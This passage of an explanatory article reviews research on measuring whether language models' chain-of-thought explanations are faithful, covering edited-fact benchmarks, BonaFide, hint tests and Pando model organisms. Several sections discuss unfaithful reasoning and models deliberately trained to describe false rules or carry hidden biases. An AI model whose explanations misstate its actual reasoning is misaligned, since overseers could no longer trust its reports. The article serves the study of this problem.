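A different question, such as "Is Berlin the capital of France?", would separate the two explanations. If the smaller model had to predict the answer, the Berlin explanation would suggest "Yes" and the London explanation "No". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a metric of this kind. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a related question. The explanation counts as faithful if it makes the predictions more accurate.

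### What filler tokens responds to

Some algebra helps to explain the success of filler tokens. Let p(u) and p(v) be the model's probability for its answer with the faithful and the unfaithful explanation, and let q(u) and q(v) be the probabilities after dots replace them. The metric prefers the faithful explanation if

p(u) − q(u) > p(v) − q(v)

Once dots replace the two explanations, they differ only in length, so q(u) and q(v) may be about equal. If they are, they cancel out, and the metric ranks higher whichever explanation makes the model more confident. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each whole explanation with the same short filler, which makes q(u) and q(v) cancel exactly. This improved diagnosticity on every task except object counting, where it stayed about the same.

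With in-context editing, the prompt might state that Rihanna is a lawyer. One explanation repeats this, and the other calls her a researcher. This contradiction may well make a model less confident, so the high score on fact-checking shows that the metric can detect an explanation that conflicts with the model's facts.

It is harder to detect which of its facts the model used. A model asked "Is Rihanna a researcher?" could answer "No" because she is a singer or because it has no record of any research by her. Both reasons could be consistent with everything the model has learned, even if only one affected the answer. Most of the pairs in this benchmark don't test that distinction.

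Results with other explanations and editing methods give more reason for caution. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, filler tokens scored 0.485 on fact-checking, 0.495 on analogy, 0.528 on object counting and 0.507 on multi-hop reasoning. Paraphrasing was now the best metric overall, scoring 0.670 on multi-hop reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava report no significant difference between supplied and model-written explanations, but the score for filler tokens fell from 0.828 to 0.485, which is a large drop for anyone who wants to use that metric. Part of the drop may come from bad labels. They found that on the analogy and object-counting tasks, the model's own explanations often failed to reflect the edits. When that happens, neither explanation in a pair is clearly the faithful one.

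The scores also vary with the model. On fact-checking, filler tokens scored 0.828 with the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.578 with the version trained to follow instructions. From 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, their score fell from 0.934 to 0.218 on analogy but rose from 0.663 to 0.903 on object counting.

### When an edit fails

All these scores depend on the edits having worked. If a model still relies on Paris being the capital after it was edited to treat Lyon as the capital, the "faithful" label may be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. The explanation that matches the edit should have lower perplexity under the edited model than the other one.

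With in-context editing, nearly all the fact-checking pairs passed, but fewer than half of the analogy pairs did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the analogy edits conflicted with widely known facts about capital cities. In the published version, they warn that the in-context results for analogy are unreliable, but they still include them in their overall ranking of the metrics.

This makes CC-SHAP's analogy scores, 0.318 with Qwen and 0.939 with Gemma, very hard to interpret. If half the labels were reversed, a metric that matched 93.9% of all the labels would be right on at most 56% of the pairs, made up of the 50% with correct labels and the 6.1% where it did not match the label. A metric that matched 31.8% could be right on anything from 18% to 82%. So the scores don't show that CC-SHAP works on Gemma or that it is inverted on Qwen.

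But failed edits may not be the whole explanation. MEMIT's edits passed the perplexity check much more often on this task, but CC-SHAP's score with Qwen fell further, to 0.246 for chains of thought and 0.130 for post-hoc explanations.

A difference in wording could be responsible. In the Berlin example, the experimenter can test either copy, so each wording can serve as the faithful explanation. In the analogy task, only the copy with the wrong capital gives a clear label, because the other copy could use either relation. The faithful explanation therefore always describes Paris as a city, and the unfaithful one always describes it as the capital. A metric that consistently rates one wording higher would get an extreme score, high or low, whatever the model's reason was.

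The same difference in wording makes the perplexity check less informative here, since a model may assign one phrase lower perplexity than the other regardless of the edit. Even on fact-checking, low perplexity shows only that an explanation fits the edited prompt. A metric that only compared the perplexities of the two explanations would score close to 1 on that task, higher than filler tokens does, without testing what caused the answer.

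A more direct check would change the edited fact and see whether the answer changes too. If a prompt that names Berlin as the capital produces "No" and one that names Paris produces "Yes", the fact affects the answer. This would test the causal part of the label, but it wouldn't show how the model uses the fact.

The MEMIT results suggest that failed edits could explain some low scores but not others. On fact-checking, MEMIT's edits succeeded far less often than in-context ones, and all the chain-of-thought metrics scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Poor labels from failed edits could produce those scores even if the metrics were good. On object counting, MEMIT's edits succeeded more often than in-context ones, yet the score for the filler tokens metric still fell from 0.630 to 0.496.

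### Tasks that reveal the reasoning

Another way to know part of a model's reasoning is to design a task whose answer reveals it. For example, a prompt can ask for the word at position a + b in a long list of different words. If the model gives the seventh word, it very probably used 7 as the sum. A chain of thought that gives the sum as 8 but ends with the seventh word is probably unfaithful.

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built the BonaFide benchmark on this principle. Because its task outputs reveal intermediate computations the model must have performed, they could label whole chains of thought and individual steps without editing the model. BonaFide has 3,066 labelled chains from 10 models on 13 tasks.

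Most of the metrics tested performed close to random guessing. Many were also strongly biased towards one verdict, and they did worse on longer chains. The best metric for whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The best for single steps was a different metric, with an AUROC of 0.59. Neither worked well in the other setting, and both required a lot of computation.

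Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore confirm that no existing metric is dependable across settings. Their results also suggest that scoring best on edited facts is not a good enough reason to choose the filler tokens metric. But the two benchmarks measure different abilities. On BonaFide, a metric must separate faithful from unfaithful chains in general, while on the edited models it only has to choose between two explanations of one answer. A metric whose scores vary a lot from question to question could do well on the edited models and poorly on BonaFide.

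Labels obtained this way cover only the part of the reasoning that the task reveals. In the list example, the answer reveals the sum but not how the model added the numbers, so a chain with the correct sum could still misdescribe the addition.

A third approach plants a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) cautions against relying on such tests alone, because omitting the hint doesn't prove that a chain is unfaithful. It recommends adding corruption-based metrics and causal mediation, which tests whether one thing affects another through an intermediate step. The poor results on BonaFide suggest that researchers should first test any such metric on the kind of chain they want to judge.

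Researchers have also built benchmarks for judging single chains of thought, including *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Labels based on human judgement also need checking. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a benchmark whose four label codes record both whether a chain is faithful and whether its answer is correct. The documentation did not match the data on which codes meant a correct answer, so the researchers worked this out from the stored answers. They also found that an incorrect answer predicted an "unfaithful" label, with an AUROC between about 0.62 and 0.75. A metric could therefore look useful on such data just by detecting incorrect answers.

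### Models trained to follow a hidden rule

Fine-tuning can install a more complicated reason than a single edited fact. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show some behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car with certain attributes, using hidden decision-tree rules. They trained some models to explain the true rule, some to give no explanation, and others to confidently describe a false rule.

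An AI agent then had to predict a model's decisions on new cases. It received 10 examples of the model's decisions and, in some runs, the output of one interpretability tool. When the models' own explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as using any tool that examined the models' internals. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the *logit lens*, which translates a layer's activations into likely next words, gave no reliable benefit.

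*Pando* therefore tests interpretability tools, not faithfulness metrics, but its models could provide pairs for testing metrics because the experimenter knows both the true rule and the false one that some models describe. Unlike most of the edited-fact pairs, these would include false explanations that a model had learned to give by itself.

The training can have side effects that change the result. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models in *How to train your model organism* and found that they had lost some general ability. On a test of chat quality, the models scored 85.7% of the original model's result. Their written reasoning had also become easy to distinguish from the original's, with a naturalness score of 46.7%.

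Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, instead of having them imitate correct answers. General ability and natural reasoning recovered significantly. The logit lens tended to become more useful for the models that improved most on tests of knowledge and chat. The lens's failure in *Pando* may therefore partly reflect damage from the original training.

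A similar pattern appeared in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which installs three harmless quirks with different training methods. The logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). This is only suggestive, because the 19 models share just three quirks. Some training methods also left traces of the quirk in activations on unrelated text, which could make it unrealistically easy to find.

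To reduce such side effects, Wang and colleagues recommend moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A smaller q should preserve more of the original model, but it also weakens the installed behaviour.

They also check whether the behaviour depends on its intended cause. One of their models is biased towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. They compare its diagnoses on medical cases that differ only in the patient's gender. If the model often diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis in both versions, it has learned to give that diagnosis regardless of gender, and an explanation based on gender would be wrong.
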